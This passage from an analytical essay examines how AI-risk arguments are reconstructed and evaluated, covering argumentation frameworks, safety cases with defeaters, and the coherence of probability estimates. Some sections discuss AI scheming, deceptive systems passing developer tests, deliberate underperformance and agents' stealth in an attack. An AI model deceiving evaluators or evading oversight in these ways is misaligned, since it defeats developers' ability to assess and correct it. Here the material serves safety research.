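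But carelessness probably doesn't explain all the disagreement. In the final campaign, alpha ranged from 0.218 to 0.753 across batches of tweets, depending mainly on who the annotators were. Some annotators may have been less careful, but annotators may also have consistently applied different standards. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) describes such a difference among people who judge whether one sentence follows from another. Some accept a conclusion that adds a small, plausible detail, and others reject it because the text doesn't strictly imply it.

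Pastor and Oostdijk (2026), in *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse*, also trained a model to predict how votes on a tweet would divide. It captured disagreement better than models trained on a single label and identified enthymemes about as well. This suggests that the disagreements were not just random slips, because a tweet's wording would not help to predict those. However, difficult wording can also cause more slips, and for most tweets two of the five votes came from validators who had seen the earlier annotations.

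A text can also be ambiguous. According to *Bucknall Case Study*, the paper on near-term AI doesn't always separate present effects from future possibilities, so the extractors had to decide how to represent them. The paper's authors could presumably say which they meant.

In other cases there may be nothing for the author to clear up. The same extractors raised the question of whether AI that helps a regime monitor its citizens causes a stable repressive regime or is part of what makes a regime repressive. An author could reasonably accept either answer.

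*A Corpus of Deep Argumentative Structures as an Explanation to Argumentative Relations* (2017) provides some evidence that equally good alternatives are common. After two annotators had disagreed, each looked at the other's version. One accepted it in 56 cases, rejected it in 69 and was unsure in 21; the other accepted it in 55, rejected it in 52 and was unsure in 39. In one case, the first annotator had written that something suppressed a good thing, "innocent people", and the second that it promoted a bad thing, "innocent people are convicted". Both describe the same harm in compatible ways. But an annotator may also have accepted the other version because their own was mistaken, and the counts don't distinguish those cases from ones where both versions were good.

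### An experiment to separate the causes

An experiment could separate these causes by testing the same readers twice and consulting the authors. Researchers would choose about thirty passages on AI risk, each a few hundred words long, by authors willing to answer questions. Six trained readers, three worried about AI and three sceptical, would each reconstruct every passage alone, in short sessions. Two months later they would redo a third of the passages without seeing their earlier work.

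Each reader would then compare their own version with a different one and say whether to keep their own, adopt the other or accept both. The author would also see both versions and rewrite the passage wherever it had failed to convey the intended meaning. Six new readers would reconstruct the rewritten passages. The three causes predict different results:

| Cause | Same reader, two months later | Reader sees the other version | New readers, rewritten passage |
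|---|---|---|---|
| Careless coding | Often writes a different version | Usually gives one up as a mistake | Differences remain |
| Ambiguous text | Usually repeats the first version | Sees that the words allow both meanings | Most differences disappear |
| Equally good reconstructions | Usually repeats the first version | Accepts both as faithful | Differences remain |

The researchers could calculate kappa for claims and links. For implicit premises, judges would decide whether two premises mean the same thing, without knowing who wrote them. Some pairs should come from two attempts by the same reader, to show how much the judges' verdicts vary when the reader's interpretation probably hasn't changed. The researchers should also check whether the worried readers agree more with each other than with the sceptics. If they do, readers' views on the conclusion may be influencing how they interpret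 the argument.

The same design would work for language models, with repeated runs in place of the two-month gap. PEEL would be an easy place to start, because its two worker models already run separately. Agreement between models calls for more caution than agreement between people, since the models may have learned the same published summary of a famous argument. Testing with unpublished passages would reduce that problem.

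## Defeasible arguments and how they are evaluated

Even if every reader reconstructed the same argument from a text, a solver could test only whether the conclusion must be true when the premises are. Few arguments about AI risk are meant to meet that standard. Carlsmith, for example, expects power-seeking only "in general and by default", and allows exceptions such as his electrical-grid AI. Such an inference is defeasible, meaning that it is reasonable but people may have to withdraw it when they learn more. Suppose an engineer concludes that an AI system will behave well in use because it behaved well in a thousand tests. If she then learns that the system can tell tests from real use, she should withdraw her conclusion, although the test results haven't changed.

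First-order logic doesn't allow conclusions to be withdrawn in this way, because whatever follows from a set of premises still follows when more are added. If "every system that passes the tests behaves well in use" is an axiom and a system passes the tests, adding that it recognises tests doesn't block the conclusion that it behaves well. Adding that it behaves badly produces a contradiction, from which anything follows. A translator could restrict the axiom to systems that can't recognise tests, but then nobody could draw the conclusion without first proving that the system can't recognise them and ruling out every other exception on the list in the same way.

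*Logical Embeddings for Argument Analysis* (Heldring and Torres, 2026) uses a strictly classical definition of an argument to measure how similar two arguments are. The premises must be consistent, logically entail the conclusion and include nothing superfluous. This definition would exclude the engineer's inference from the tests unless somebody added a premise that allowed no exceptions.

### Dung's framework

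The computer scientist Phan Minh Dung proposed a different test, which is whether an argument can survive the objections to it. Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, ignores what is inside an argument. His framework consists only of a set of arguments and a record of which ones attack which. He then defines several kinds of set:

- A set is **conflict-free** if no argument in it attacks another argument in it, or itself.
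- A set **defends** an argument if, for every attacker of that argument, some member of the set attacks the attacker.
- A set is **admissible** if it is conflict-free and defends all its members.
- A **preferred extension** is an admissible set that is not part of any larger admissible set.
- The **grounded extension** contains the arguments that nobody attacks, the arguments those defend, the arguments that all of these together defend, and so on until there is nothing to add.

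*Preferred extensions as stable models* (2008) describes an admissible set as a coherent point of view. A preferred extension is then a point of view that can't be enlarged without becoming incoherent. A framework can have several preferred extensions but only one grounded extension, which suits a more cautious reader.

Dung's principle is that whoever has the last word wins. His example is a dispute between two people whose countries are at war. The first says that negotiation is impossible because the second's government doesn't recognise his. The second replies that his government doesn't recognise hers either. These two arguments attack each other. He then says that her government is a terrorist government, which attacks her reply by justifying the refusal to recognise it. No argument attacks this last one, so it belongs to the grounded extension whether or not the accusation is true.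 It also defends his first argument, which therefore belongs there too.

### A worked example

The next table is a small invented framework about AI risk.

| | Argument | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| A | AI systems with misaligned goals will seek power | – |
| B | Trained systems lack stable goals | A |
| C | Training on long tasks produces stable goals | B |
| D | Developers would notice misalignment and correct it | A |
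| E | A deceptive system would pass the developers' tests | D |

Nobody attacks C or E, so the grounded extension starts with those two. C attacks B, and E attacks D, so together they defend A against both its attackers:

```
Step 1:  {C, E}
Step 2:  {A, C, E}
Step 3:  {A, C, E}   (nothing more to add)
```

This is also the only preferred extension. A cautious reader who knew only these five arguments would accept that AI systems with misaligned goals will seek power.

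Suppose someone adds argument F, that inspecting the system's internals reveals deception. F attacks E because developers who look inside the system don't have to rely on tests of its behaviour. E also attacks F, if we take E to mean that a deceptive system would get past any check the developers make. The grounded extension shrinks to {C}. E no longer qualifies at the first step because F attacks it, and without E nothing defends A against D.

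There are now two preferred extensions:

- **{A, C, E}:** Deception goes undetected, so nobody corrects the misalignment, and the system seeks power.
- **{C, D, F}:** Inspection exposes the deception, and developers correct the misalignment.

*AFRA* (2018), a paper that extends Dung's framework to attacks on attacks, calls an argument sceptically justified if it belongs to every preferred extension and credulously justified if it belongs to at least one. C is sceptically justified. A, D, E and F are only credulously justified, and B is neither. The framework therefore narrows the dispute to whether inspection works, because settling that question also settles A and D.

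Further information can restore the old conclusion. If someone adds that current inspection methods miss most deception, and nobody replies, the grounded extension again contains A, C and E. No one has to delete an earlier argument, whereas in first-order logic someone would have had to rewrite an axiom.

However, E attacks F only if "tests" is read broadly enough to include inspection. If E is only about tests of behaviour, F still attacks E but E doesn't attack F, so the grounded extension is {C, D, F} and A is out. Dung's framework doesn't determine which reading is right, so whoever draws the attacks has to choose.

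### Attacks on premises, conclusions and links

A structured framework makes such choices easier to examine by showing what each argument contains. The best known is ASPIC+, which Henry Prakken and Sanjay Modgil developed. It builds arguments from premises and two kinds of rule: strict rules, which have no exceptions, and defeasible rules, which hold normally. Argument A could have the premise that developers will train systems with misaligned goals, and the defeasible rule that a system with misaligned goals normally seeks power. An opponent can attack it in three places:

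| Type of attack | Target | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Undermining | A premise | Trained systems lack stable goals, so they have no misaligned ones (B) |
| Rebutting | The conclusion | Gaining power never helped these systems in training, so they won't seek it |
| Undercutting | The link between them | Developers would correct a misaligned system before it sought power (D) |

A critic who makes the undercutting attack describes a circumstance in which the usual step from goals to behaviour fails. She grants that some systems will have misaligned goals and gives no general reason to think AI won't seek power. Critics writing in prose often don't make clear which of the three attacks they mean, and a defender who answers the wrong one may seem evasive. An opponent has fewer options against a strict rule, because she can't deny its conclusion while accepting all its premises.

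Once the arguments are complete, a program finds the attacks between them and passes these to a framework like Dung's. ASPIC+ also allows preferences between arguments. If E's conclusion is that deception goes undetected and F's is that developers detect it, the two rebut each other. A reader who trusts the evidence for inspection more can rank F above E. E's attack then fails, and the grounded extension becomes {C, D, F}. A preference can cancel a rebutting or undermining attack but not an undercutting one, because an exception to a rule applies however strongly the reader prefers the rule.

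Stephen Toulmin had described the parts of everyday arguments decades earlier, in *The Uses of Argument* (1958). In his scheme, data support a claim through a warrant, a general statement that justifies the step. Backing supports the warrant, a qualifier such as "presumably" shows how strong the claim is, and a rebuttal states the exceptions. In Argument A, the data are that a system has misaligned goals, the warrant is that such systems seek power, the qualifier is "presumably", and the rebuttal is "unless developers notice and correct the misalignment". The scheme keeps qualifications that a first-order formula tends to lose, but it has no procedure for deciding whether the claim stands after someone has answered the rebuttal, which is the problem Dung set out to solve. Dung praised Toulmin's account of how arguments are built but thought an account of when to accept them was missing.

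Weighted frameworks instead attach a number to each attack. In one version, the user sets a budget and may ignore attacks whose total weight is within it. If F's attack on E has a weight of 1 and every other attack has a weight of 5, a budget of 1 lets the user ignore F's attack and accept A. With a budget of 0, the result is the same as in Dung's framework. Weights distinguish a minor doubt from a serious objection, but someone has to supply them.

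### Weak attacks and split arguments

In Dung's original framework, every attack counts equally. Thorstad's point about not robbing a bank isn't in the worked example, but if someone added it as an attack on A and nobody answered it, A would drop out of every admissible set. A poor objection would have the same effect. One unanswered objection is enough to block a conclusion, and a debate with many participants will produce plenty of them.

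One advantage of counting all attacks equally is that ten restatements of an objection have no more effect than one. Preferences between arguments help with weak objections, but people who disagree about the quality of the evidence will then disagree about the ranking.

The result also depends on how people split the arguments, which is a serious problem if, as the previous section suggested, careful readers often split them differently. Argument D contains two claims, that developers would notice misalignment and that they would correct what they noticed. If a second reader enters these as separate attacks on A, E answers the claim about noticing but not the one about correcting. A then has an unanswered attacker, so the grounded extension no longer includes it. The second reader has added no information, but the split leaves out the fact that developers can't correct what they haven't noticed.

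*Subargument Argumentation Frameworks* (2026) addresses this by recording both which arguments directly attack others and which are parts of others. If the claim about noticing is recorded as part of D, an attack on that claim also counts against D. This fixes the example only if the person splitting the argument sees that one part depends on the other.

### Safety cases with recorded defeaters

The safety case is the nearest thing to a working application of these ideas in AI. It is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to deploy in a particular setting. Safety engineers call a doubt about such an argument a defeater. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies Assurance 2.0, a method by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, to a template for arguing that an AI system can't give significant help to cyberattackers.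 The paper sorts defeaters into the same three types as attacks in ASPIC+. Rebutting defeaters challenge a claim, undermining defeaters challenge the evidence, and undercutting defeaters challenge the inference from evidence to claim.

In Assurance 2.0, the developer first builds a positive case, then searches for defeaters and tries to resolve them, and finally judges whether any remaining doubts are small enough to accept. The positive case uses classical logic as far as possible. In one fragment, the main claim is that the company would detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take its system offline within seven days. The three supporting claims are that monitoring detects the attack, the company revises its safety case, and it shuts the system down, each within a set time. These imply the main claim only if the steps follow one another without delay, so the case includes this condition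 as a separate "side-claim", much like Toulmin's warrant. A successful drill of the emergency procedure supports the claim about shutdown. A defeater attacks that support with evidence that the company would not follow the procedure under pressure.

If the team confirms a defeater, the claim it targets becomes unsupported, or false if the defeater directly contradicts it. The claims above that one also lose their support, up to the top claim. A defeater that the team can neither confirm nor refute has the same effect, so the burden of proof is on whoever says the system is safe. This is close to the grounded extension, which also excluded A when E and F were deadlocked.

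The two methods treat an answered defeater differently. In Dung's framework, a fully defended argument has the same status as if no one had attacked it. Barrett, Fox and colleagues leave open whether answering a defeater should only restore the original confidence or raise it further. There is a case for raising it, since a claim that has survived a hard search for objections seems better supported than one nobody has examined.

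That depends on how thorough the search was. *Defeater Cards* (2026), which uses an example about drones, says that engineers lack systematic methods for documenting how they find, evaluate and resolve defeaters. It warns that this makes it easier to game audits and project false confidence. For example, a company could record a dozen easy doubts and leave out the difficult one. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) quotes Rushby and colleagues' view that a systematic search for defeaters may counteract confirmation bias, but a developer searching its own case still has an incentive to find few. Barrett, Fox and colleagues therefore recommend three rounds of criticism, by the team itself, by colleagues outside the team, and by external reviewers, whom they compare to a prosecutor whose bias offsets that of the defence. Their best evidence is an external review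 that found a risk of inadvertent launch in a missile defence system.

### An outside review of a scheming argument

Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro can't cause severe harm by scheming, meaning covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need to be both as stealthy as the most skilled humans and aware of its own situation. Tests suggest that Gemini lacks at least one of these abilities.

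*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett et al., 2026) reports how six people searched this argument for defeaters over three months, each working about one day a week. The reviewers raised objections of all three types. They rebut the claim that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm by pointing to the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, in which a faulty update crashed 8.5 million Windows systems. They undermine the evidence that scheming requires situational awareness by arguing that the cited sources support only a weaker claim. They undercut the step from test results to the conclusion that the model can't scheme by pointing out that the safety case doesn't rule out deliberate underperformance.

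The CrowdStrike example is strong because a single bad change caused enormous losses without anybody hiding anything. The reviewers' other example is weaker. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million through faulty code, which is less than half the $1 billion threshold the reviewers adopted for severe harm. They chose their own threshold because the safety case doesn't define severe harm, and another Google DeepMind paper defines it only as incidents "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity". So an opponent could also question the CrowdStrike example by setting a higher threshold.

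The reviewers also say that a safety case should state what observed behaviour would make it invalid. Google DeepMind's case covers the model's immediate successors for four months but gives no measurable conditions for withdrawing the case sooner. Stating such conditions is valuable for a defeasible argument because its authors then commit in advance to what would change their minds.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, tried to reuse the argument for an imaginary company, RobotCorp, that wants a Gemini coding agent to write software for robots working alongside people. They recorded the defeaters in a table. Three entries, reworded, were:

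| Claim attacked | Defeater | Status | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight that works for people works for AI | AI systems work faster and produce more output | Superseded by stricter controls | Low |
| Without exceptional stealth, an agent under oversight can't cause harm | The agent may act before anyone can respond | Unresolved | High |
| Four safety properties are enough together | All four may fail for the same reason | Open | High |

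The status and severity columns hold information that Dung's framework omits, and they show the team where to work next. The team could not make a convincing case for deployment, so it added controls and changed the decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether to invest in developing the controls further. An engineer can respond to a good objection by changing the product, which someone arguing about AI in general can't do.

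The trial shows that a team can use such a table, but not that the table makes anything safer. RobotCorp is fictional, and the team had little real evidence to enter. The test also wasn't independent, because Bloomfield co-created Assurance 2.0. The team thinks that arguments from inability will probably no longer work for the most capable systems, and cites the stealth and situational awareness that OpenAI's agents showed in their 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face.

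### Language models as critics

Language models could greatly reduce the work of searching for defeaters. Barrett, Fox and colleagues list automatic searches by language models as one aid for a team, along with checklists and an exercise in which the team imagines that the safety case has failed and asks why. In the experiment they report, however, the models judged how likely existing defeaters were to hold. Copies of GPT-4o-mini played 50 experts in roles such as economist and policy analyst, and revised their estimates over up to five rounds. For seven of eight defeaters, the average estimate was between 62% and 73%. The eighth, that models scheme and bypass fine-tuning, averaged 19%.

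Repeated runs gave similar answers, so the method is consistent. But all 50 experts were the same model, so this consistency doesn't show that the answers are right. The estimates are also too close together to help a team choose between the seven. In an earlier test on 100 forecasting questions, the method was better calibrated than the forecasting site Metaculus, but those questions had definite answers, and it is less clear what would count as a correct answer for a defeater like "developers are disincentivized from shutdowns".

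Automatic generation could also produce too many defeaters. If every unresolved defeater leaves a claim unsupported, a model that writes hundreds of them can block any safety case, and people have to sort the serious ones from the rest. Barrett, Fox and colleagues suggest ranking defeaters by how likely they are to hold, how much they would weaken the argument and how much work they would take to resolve. This would help, though for now ranking by likelihood would rely on estimates like the ones above.

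### Applying this to the AI risk debate

None of the large maps described earlier contains enough information to calculate an extension. Cottier and Shah's arrows are "soft relations", and MTAIR's arrows show how one node changes the probability of another. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues came closer when they sketched the argument of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) as four claims: current techniques can produce superintelligence, it would not be aligned with human survival, it would overpower human oversight, and the first lethal failure would be final. The argument needs all four, so an unanswered attack on any of them would defeat it. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues suspected that nobody could dismiss every significant defeater, but they recorded almost none. They did note that capability may stop growing with computing power and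 data before it reaches superintelligence.

PEEL's output would be easier to convert, because each divergence amounts to a mutual attack, but the result would not be very informative. The three root disagreements between LeCun and Yampolskiy would become three separate mutual attacks, which give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 preferred extensions, most of them describing positions that neither man holds. The grounded extension would contain none of the disputed claims. A more informative result would require adding each man's replies to the other, but they were interviewed separately.

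A written exchange such as Häggström's with Müller and Cannon would be a better place to start, because the texts show which argument is a reply to which. But in a framework built from those two papers alone, Häggström would win simply because he wrote second.

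## Checking the probabilities attached to a map

In Dung's framework an argument is either in an extension or out of it, so a reader who is 20% confident in an argument cannot record that. Many writers on AI risk attach credences to their claims, and credences can contradict each other just as premises can. Credences are coherent if they obey the rules of probability, and a program can test this without any information about AI.

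### The rules and the general test

Five rules do most of the work. P(B | A) means the probability of B given that A is true.

- **Complements:** P(A) + P(not A) = 1.
- **Consequences:** If A implies B, P(A) can't exceed P(B). Extinction by 2050 can't be more probable than extinction by 2100.
- **Conjunctions:** P(A and B) can't exceed P(A) or P(B), and it can't be lower than P(A) + P(B) − 1. If two claims each have a probability of 80%, the probability that both are true is at least 60%.
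- **Chain rule:** P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A).
- **Total probability:** P(B) = P(A) × P(B | A) + P(not A) × P(B | not A).

Credences can pass these tests for every pair of claims and still be jointly inconsistent. Suppose a developer has three safeguards, thinks each has a 50% chance of failing, and thinks any two have a 5% chance of both failing. Every pair satisfies the rule for conjunctions. But the chance that the first or second fails is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.05 = 0.95, which leaves only a 5% chance that neither fails. Since the third has a 50% chance of failing, there must be at least a 45% chance that it fails along with the first or second. The developer's estimates allow at most 10%, which is 5% for each pair.

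The general test covers such cases. A program lists every combination of true and false claims (eight combinations for three claims) and looks for probabilities for these combinations that add up to 1 and reproduce every stated credence. If such probabilities exist, the credences are coherent. Each credence becomes a linear equation, so standard software can do the search. However, the number of combinations doubles with each added claim and passes a million at twenty claims.

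The test can find a fault only if someone has stated more probabilities than are needed to determine the full set. A Bayesian network with one complete table per node always passes, because its tables determine a single set of probabilities. The swapped figures in AMTAIR's sprinkler example were discovered only because the program used eighteen questions when seven would have been enough.

### Bets and accuracy

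The traditional argument for coherence uses bets. Someone who gives a claim a probability of 60% should consider 60 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true. If she gives 60% each to "governments will ban superintelligence" and "they won't", she will pay $1.20 for the two tickets. Exactly one of them pays $1, so she loses 20 cents whatever governments do.

The argument also works without bets, which are a strange basis for reasoning about human extinction because nobody could collect. Suppose we score each forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. One of the two claims about the ban will be true and the other false, so her combined score is log(0.6 × 0.4), or log 0.24. If she had given both claims 50%, her score would have been log 0.25, which is better whichever claim is true, so she can improve her score without learning anything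 about governments.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) uses this guaranteed improvement to measure incoherence. The measure is zero for coherent forecasts and grows smoothly, so a forecaster who says 48% one day and 50% the next gets only a tiny penalty. It also penalizes errors near 0 and 1 more heavily, which is right because the difference between 1% and 11% usually matters more than the difference between 50% and 60%.

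### Carlsmith's six numbers

Carlsmith's credences are a simple case for the chain rule, because each is conditional on the premises before it:

| Premise | Credence | Product so far | A reason he gives for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems are feasible by 2070 | 65% | 65% | None; he relies on forecasts he doesn't discuss in the report |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | Collections of specialised systems may do the same work |
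| 3. Safe ones are much harder to build than attractive unsafe ones | 40% | 20.8% | Training against visible power-seeking may go a long way |
| 4. Some seek power with large effects | 65% | 13.5% | Smaller accidents may lead people to respond in time |
| 5. This disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% | $1 trillion of damage, about six Hurricane Katrinas, is far less than that |
| 6. That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | None; he says he hasn't thought about it very much |

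He rounds the result to 5%. Any six numbers between 0 and 1 would be equally coherent, so the multiplication is the only thing to check here.

In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%, but he gave only the new total. To get from 5.1% to 10% by changing one credence, he would have had to nearly double it, and only those for premises 3 and 5 are low enough for that. But he may instead have raised several credences a little, or given more weight to catastrophes that don't fit the premises. He had presented the six credences as a way to locate disagreement, but without a new set, readers can't tell where his own view changed.

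Meyer's *Context and Theoretical Foundations* also presents Carlsmith's argument as six premises with probabilities, but lists 0.80, 0.95, 0.40, 0.65, 0.50 and 0.65. It gives the result as about 0.05, although these numbers multiply to 0.064.

Meyer probably combined a total from one version of Carlsmith's paper with a list of probabilities from another, rather than making an arithmetic error. According to one footnote, the paper exists in several versions with slightly different estimates, and the thesis mainly uses the one the MTAIR team worked from. The footnotes to the individual premises then give a different list: 0.65, 0.40, 0.70, 0.65, 0.40 and 0.95, which multiplies to about 0.045. The stated 0.05 is closest to the product in Carlsmith's own report.

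The premises don't match either. The second premise in the main text is that AI systems will pursue objectives in the world, with a probability of 0.95, but its footnote is about the difficulty of alignment, with a probability of 0.40. If 0.05 were changed to 0.064, the chapter would pass an automated check of the multiplication but still misreport Carlsmith.

### When a group's numbers don't fit

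In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) looked for forecasting questions whose answers would change people's minds about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. A conditional tree is a simplified Bayesian network that shows how the probability of extinction would change if some earlier event did or didn't happen. The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) and turned the interviews into 75 questions. In ratings by eight superforecasters, the questions that resolve by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from forecasting platforms.

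One question asks whether, by 2030, AI systems will be keeping a substantial number of people from their money, from voting or from moving freely. In the experts' tree, which Meyer's *Context and Theoretical Foundations* reproduces, this event has a probability of 37%. The probability of extinction is 31.6% if it happens and 14.3% if it doesn't. By the rule of total probability, the overall probability should be

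0.37 × 0.316 + 0.63 × 0.143 = 0.207.

The tree gives it as 17%. The other two questions in the same diagram imply 17.5% and 18.9%.

None of this shows that any expert was incoherent, because the tree combines answers from different people. To save time, each expert answered only a random subset of the questions, and five of the eleven answered this one. McCaslin and colleagues took the whole group's mean probability of extinction, 17%, and multiplied it by the average factor by which those five would raise or lower their own estimates. If a respondent gave the event and extinction together a higher probability than extinction alone, the survey prompted them to revise, and the researchers followed up with anyone whose answers were still inconsistent.

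Averages can also be incoherent when everyone answers every question. Suppose two experts, both coherent, give these invented figures:

| | Event happens | Extinction if it does | Extinction if it doesn't | Extinction overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 20% | 50% | 5% | 14% |
| Expert 2 | 80% | 10% | 5% | 9% |
| Mean | 50% | 30% | 5% | 11.5% |

The first three means imply an overall probability of 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 17.5%, but the experts' own overall figures average 11.5%. The gap arises because the expert who would be most alarmed by the event also thinks it least likely.

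The superforecasters' answers to the question about money and voting show the same pattern in an extreme form. On average, they gave the event a probability of 16% and said it would multiply the risk of extinction by 13.4. The two averages are incompatible, because 0.16 × 13.4 is more than 2, which would make "the event and extinction" more than twice as probable as extinction. Most of this comes from one respondent, who gave the event a probability of 0.5% but said it would raise the risk of extinction from 0.1% to 10%. Those answers are coherent, because 0.5% of 10% is 0.05%, which is less than 0.1%. But that hundredfold increase dominates the average increase across the eight respondents, while the other seven supply nearly all of the 16%.

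The medians of a group's probabilities can also be inconsistent, even when each person's are consistent. If three people each give 80% to a different one of three mutually exclusive outcomes and 10% to each of the others, the median for every outcome is 10%, and the medians add up to 30%. For the same reason, the median of the Carlsmith reviewers' final estimates need not equal the product of their median credences. A program should therefore test each person's numbers separately, because a failure in a group's summary may only reflect how the numbers were combined.

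For four of the questions, McCaslin and colleagues asked superforecasters for the kind of list the general test looks for. Seven of them gave a probability for each of the sixteen combinations of answers, and a probability of extinction given each combination. The sixteen probabilities had to add up to 100%, and the form displayed the overall extinction risk implied by the answers. Two people's overall estimates were much higher than in the earlier survey, rising from 0.1% to 0.4% and from 1% to 4.2%. Several months had passed, so news about AI may have been the reason, but McCaslin and colleagues also mention thinking through the scenarios as a possible reason.

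### Testing language models that forecast

A system such as AMTAIR asks a language model more than a hundred questions to fill in the probabilities for one network, so it matters whether the answers are consistent with each other. Paleka and colleagues tested this on ordinary forecasting questions, 242 from the platforms Metaculus and Manifold and 1,000 that a program had generated from news articles. All the questions resolved in mid-2024, after the models' training data ended. GPT-4o then combined them into logically related sets, such as "Will P happen?", "Will P and Q both happen?" and "If P happens, will Q?". The forecasting model was given each question separately. Most models answered 5,000 sets, covering ten consistency rules.

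A set counted as a failure if it was at least as incoherent as giving 50% to a claim and 60% to its negation. The table shows how often OpenAI's o1-mini, then one of the best reasoning models, failed each of six of the ten rules. It also shows how strongly incoherence correlated with forecasting error across all the models tested. The measure of error is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Always forecasting 50% gives a score of 0.25. A correlation near 1 means that less coherent models were also less accurate.

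| Rule | o1-mini's failures: platform questions | o1-mini's failures: news questions | Correlation with error: platform | Correlation with error: news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complements | 58% | 52% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Same answer to a reworded question | 56% | 53% | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequences | 27% | 18% | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Conjunction bounds | 24% | 23% | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Chain rule | 41% | 66% | 0.92 | 0.71 |
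| Total probability | 47% | 45% | 0.20 | −0.11 |

The models date from 2024, and current ones may fail much less often. The correlations are more interesting than the failure rates because they suggest that some coherence tests can help predict accuracy before anyone knows the outcome. The chain rule test had the strongest correlation with forecasting error, higher than that of MMLU, a general knowledge test whose correlation was 0.55 on the platform questions and 0.38 on the news questions. Part of the connection must come from better models being both more coherent and more accurate, and Paleka and colleagues warn that they tested only a limited selection of forecasters. The test of total probability, the natural one for a conditional tree, was almost useless for predicting accuracy when they used the betting measure.

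One reason may be that a forecaster can satisfy some rules without knowing anything. Answering 50% to every question passes the tests for complements, rewording and total probability. It fails the chain rule test, because the probability of both events happening would have to be 0.5 × 0.5, which is 25%, not 50%.

Paleka and colleagues also tried to improve a forecaster by making it coherent. Their program took GPT-4o-mini's answer to a question, asked the model related questions, and moved all the answers to the nearest coherent set, with "nearest" defined by the measure of guaranteed improvement. This made the model more coherent on the rules the program enforced, but it didn't reliably help with other rules or make the forecasts more accurate. These results are consistent with the guaranteed improvement described above, because the guarantee covers the total score for the whole set of related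 questions, not the score for any single question.

The researchers have also published 3,000 checks on questions that resolve in 2028, which anyone can run on a forecaster now. Similar checks could be run on the claims in an AI risk map, but a good result would be weaker evidence of accuracy, because researchers can't compare coherence with accuracy on claims about human extinction the way they could on the 2024 questions.

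### Are long chains misleading?

The probabilities in a map can be coherent even if it was unwise to divide the prediction into six steps. Eliezer Yudkowsky describes a "multiple-stage fallacy," in which someone breaks an outcome into many stages, gives each a moderate probability, and multiplies them to get a number that is far too low. Carlsmith cites this complaint and describes three versions of the problem.

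People may not imagine the earlier premises being true when estimating the probability of a later one. By premise 5, the reader should be picturing a world in which AI systems have already sought power and caused more than $1 trillion of damage. Someone who is still picturing today's world will give too low a probability.

The second is that the result may depend on the number of premises. People are reluctant to say 99%, so they may say 90% for a premise that is nearly certain. Ten premises at 99% multiply to about 90%, while ten at 90% multiply to about 35%. The same reluctance exaggerates the danger when the list contains things that must all go right, as Nate Soares's does.

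The third is that the conclusion may be true even if a premise is false. Carlsmith therefore calls his figure a lower bound for catastrophes from power-seeking AI, and would add perhaps one or two percentage points for routes that don't fit the premises. That addition is a guess, not derived from premises, so a critic who thinks the omitted routes are the most likely ones has no premise about them to dispute. His estimate also excludes catastrophes that don't involve power-seeking by AI, such as people using AI to seize power for themselves.

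Carlsmith defends the method by pointing out that a short argument can hide how many things have to happen, and that some outcomes do require many conditions. A bias in one method also doesn't show that another is better. To test the effect of length, he restated the argument with three premises and gave them 65%, 35% and 20%, which again comes to about 5%. The match is weaker support than independent agreement would be, because he had tried to keep all his numbers consistent and says he had grown used to thinking in terms of the six premises.

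A program can check the restatement's probability against the original's. If all six original premises are true, so are the three in the restatement, which means the restatement can't be less probable. Yet multiplying the premises' probabilities gives 4.6% for the restatement and 5.1% for the original, which strictly speaking breaks the rule for consequences. Carlsmith rounds both to 5% and says that small differences are "in the noise", so the discrepancy matters little. A useful checker needs a tolerance like the one in the language model study.

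Hidden dependence between premises is a separate problem. The chain rule for multiplying probabilities holds however the causes are arranged, provided that each number is conditional on everything before it. The product can be wrong when people supply numbers that aren't. *Uncertainty, Structure, and Optimal Integration*, the forum post behind the hand-built Bayesian network described earlier, goes too far in saying that multiplying a chain of probabilities assumes a single path of cause and effect.

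Suppose two premises both depend on whether companies are racing each other, which has a probability of 50%. Each premise has a probability of 90% if they are racing and 10% if they aren't. Each is therefore 50% probable overall, and someone who multiplies those figures gets 25%. The correct answer is

0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.41.

The chain should use the conditional probability, 82%, because a race is much more likely if the first premise is true. This kind of dependence makes a chain of dangerous steps more probable than it looks, but it makes a set of evidence weaker than it looks. *Uncertainty, Structure, and Optimal Integration* includes a story in which Abraham Lincoln declines to treat a second report as corroboration until he knows that it isn't the first one arriving by another channel.

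Meyer's *Discussion* suggests adding a node for the shared cause or, if nobody knows how strong the dependence is, calculating the result under the most extreme possibilities. The second method shows how much Carlsmith's argument depends on the word "given". If his six credences were unconditional, the rule for conjunctions would only limit the probability that all six premises are true to between 0% and 40%.

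### Coherent and wrong

Assigning 99% to each of Carlsmith's premises implies a 94% probability of catastrophe, while assigning 1% to each implies a probability of one in a trillion. Both sets of probabilities are coherent, so both pass the general test, even though at least one is badly wrong.

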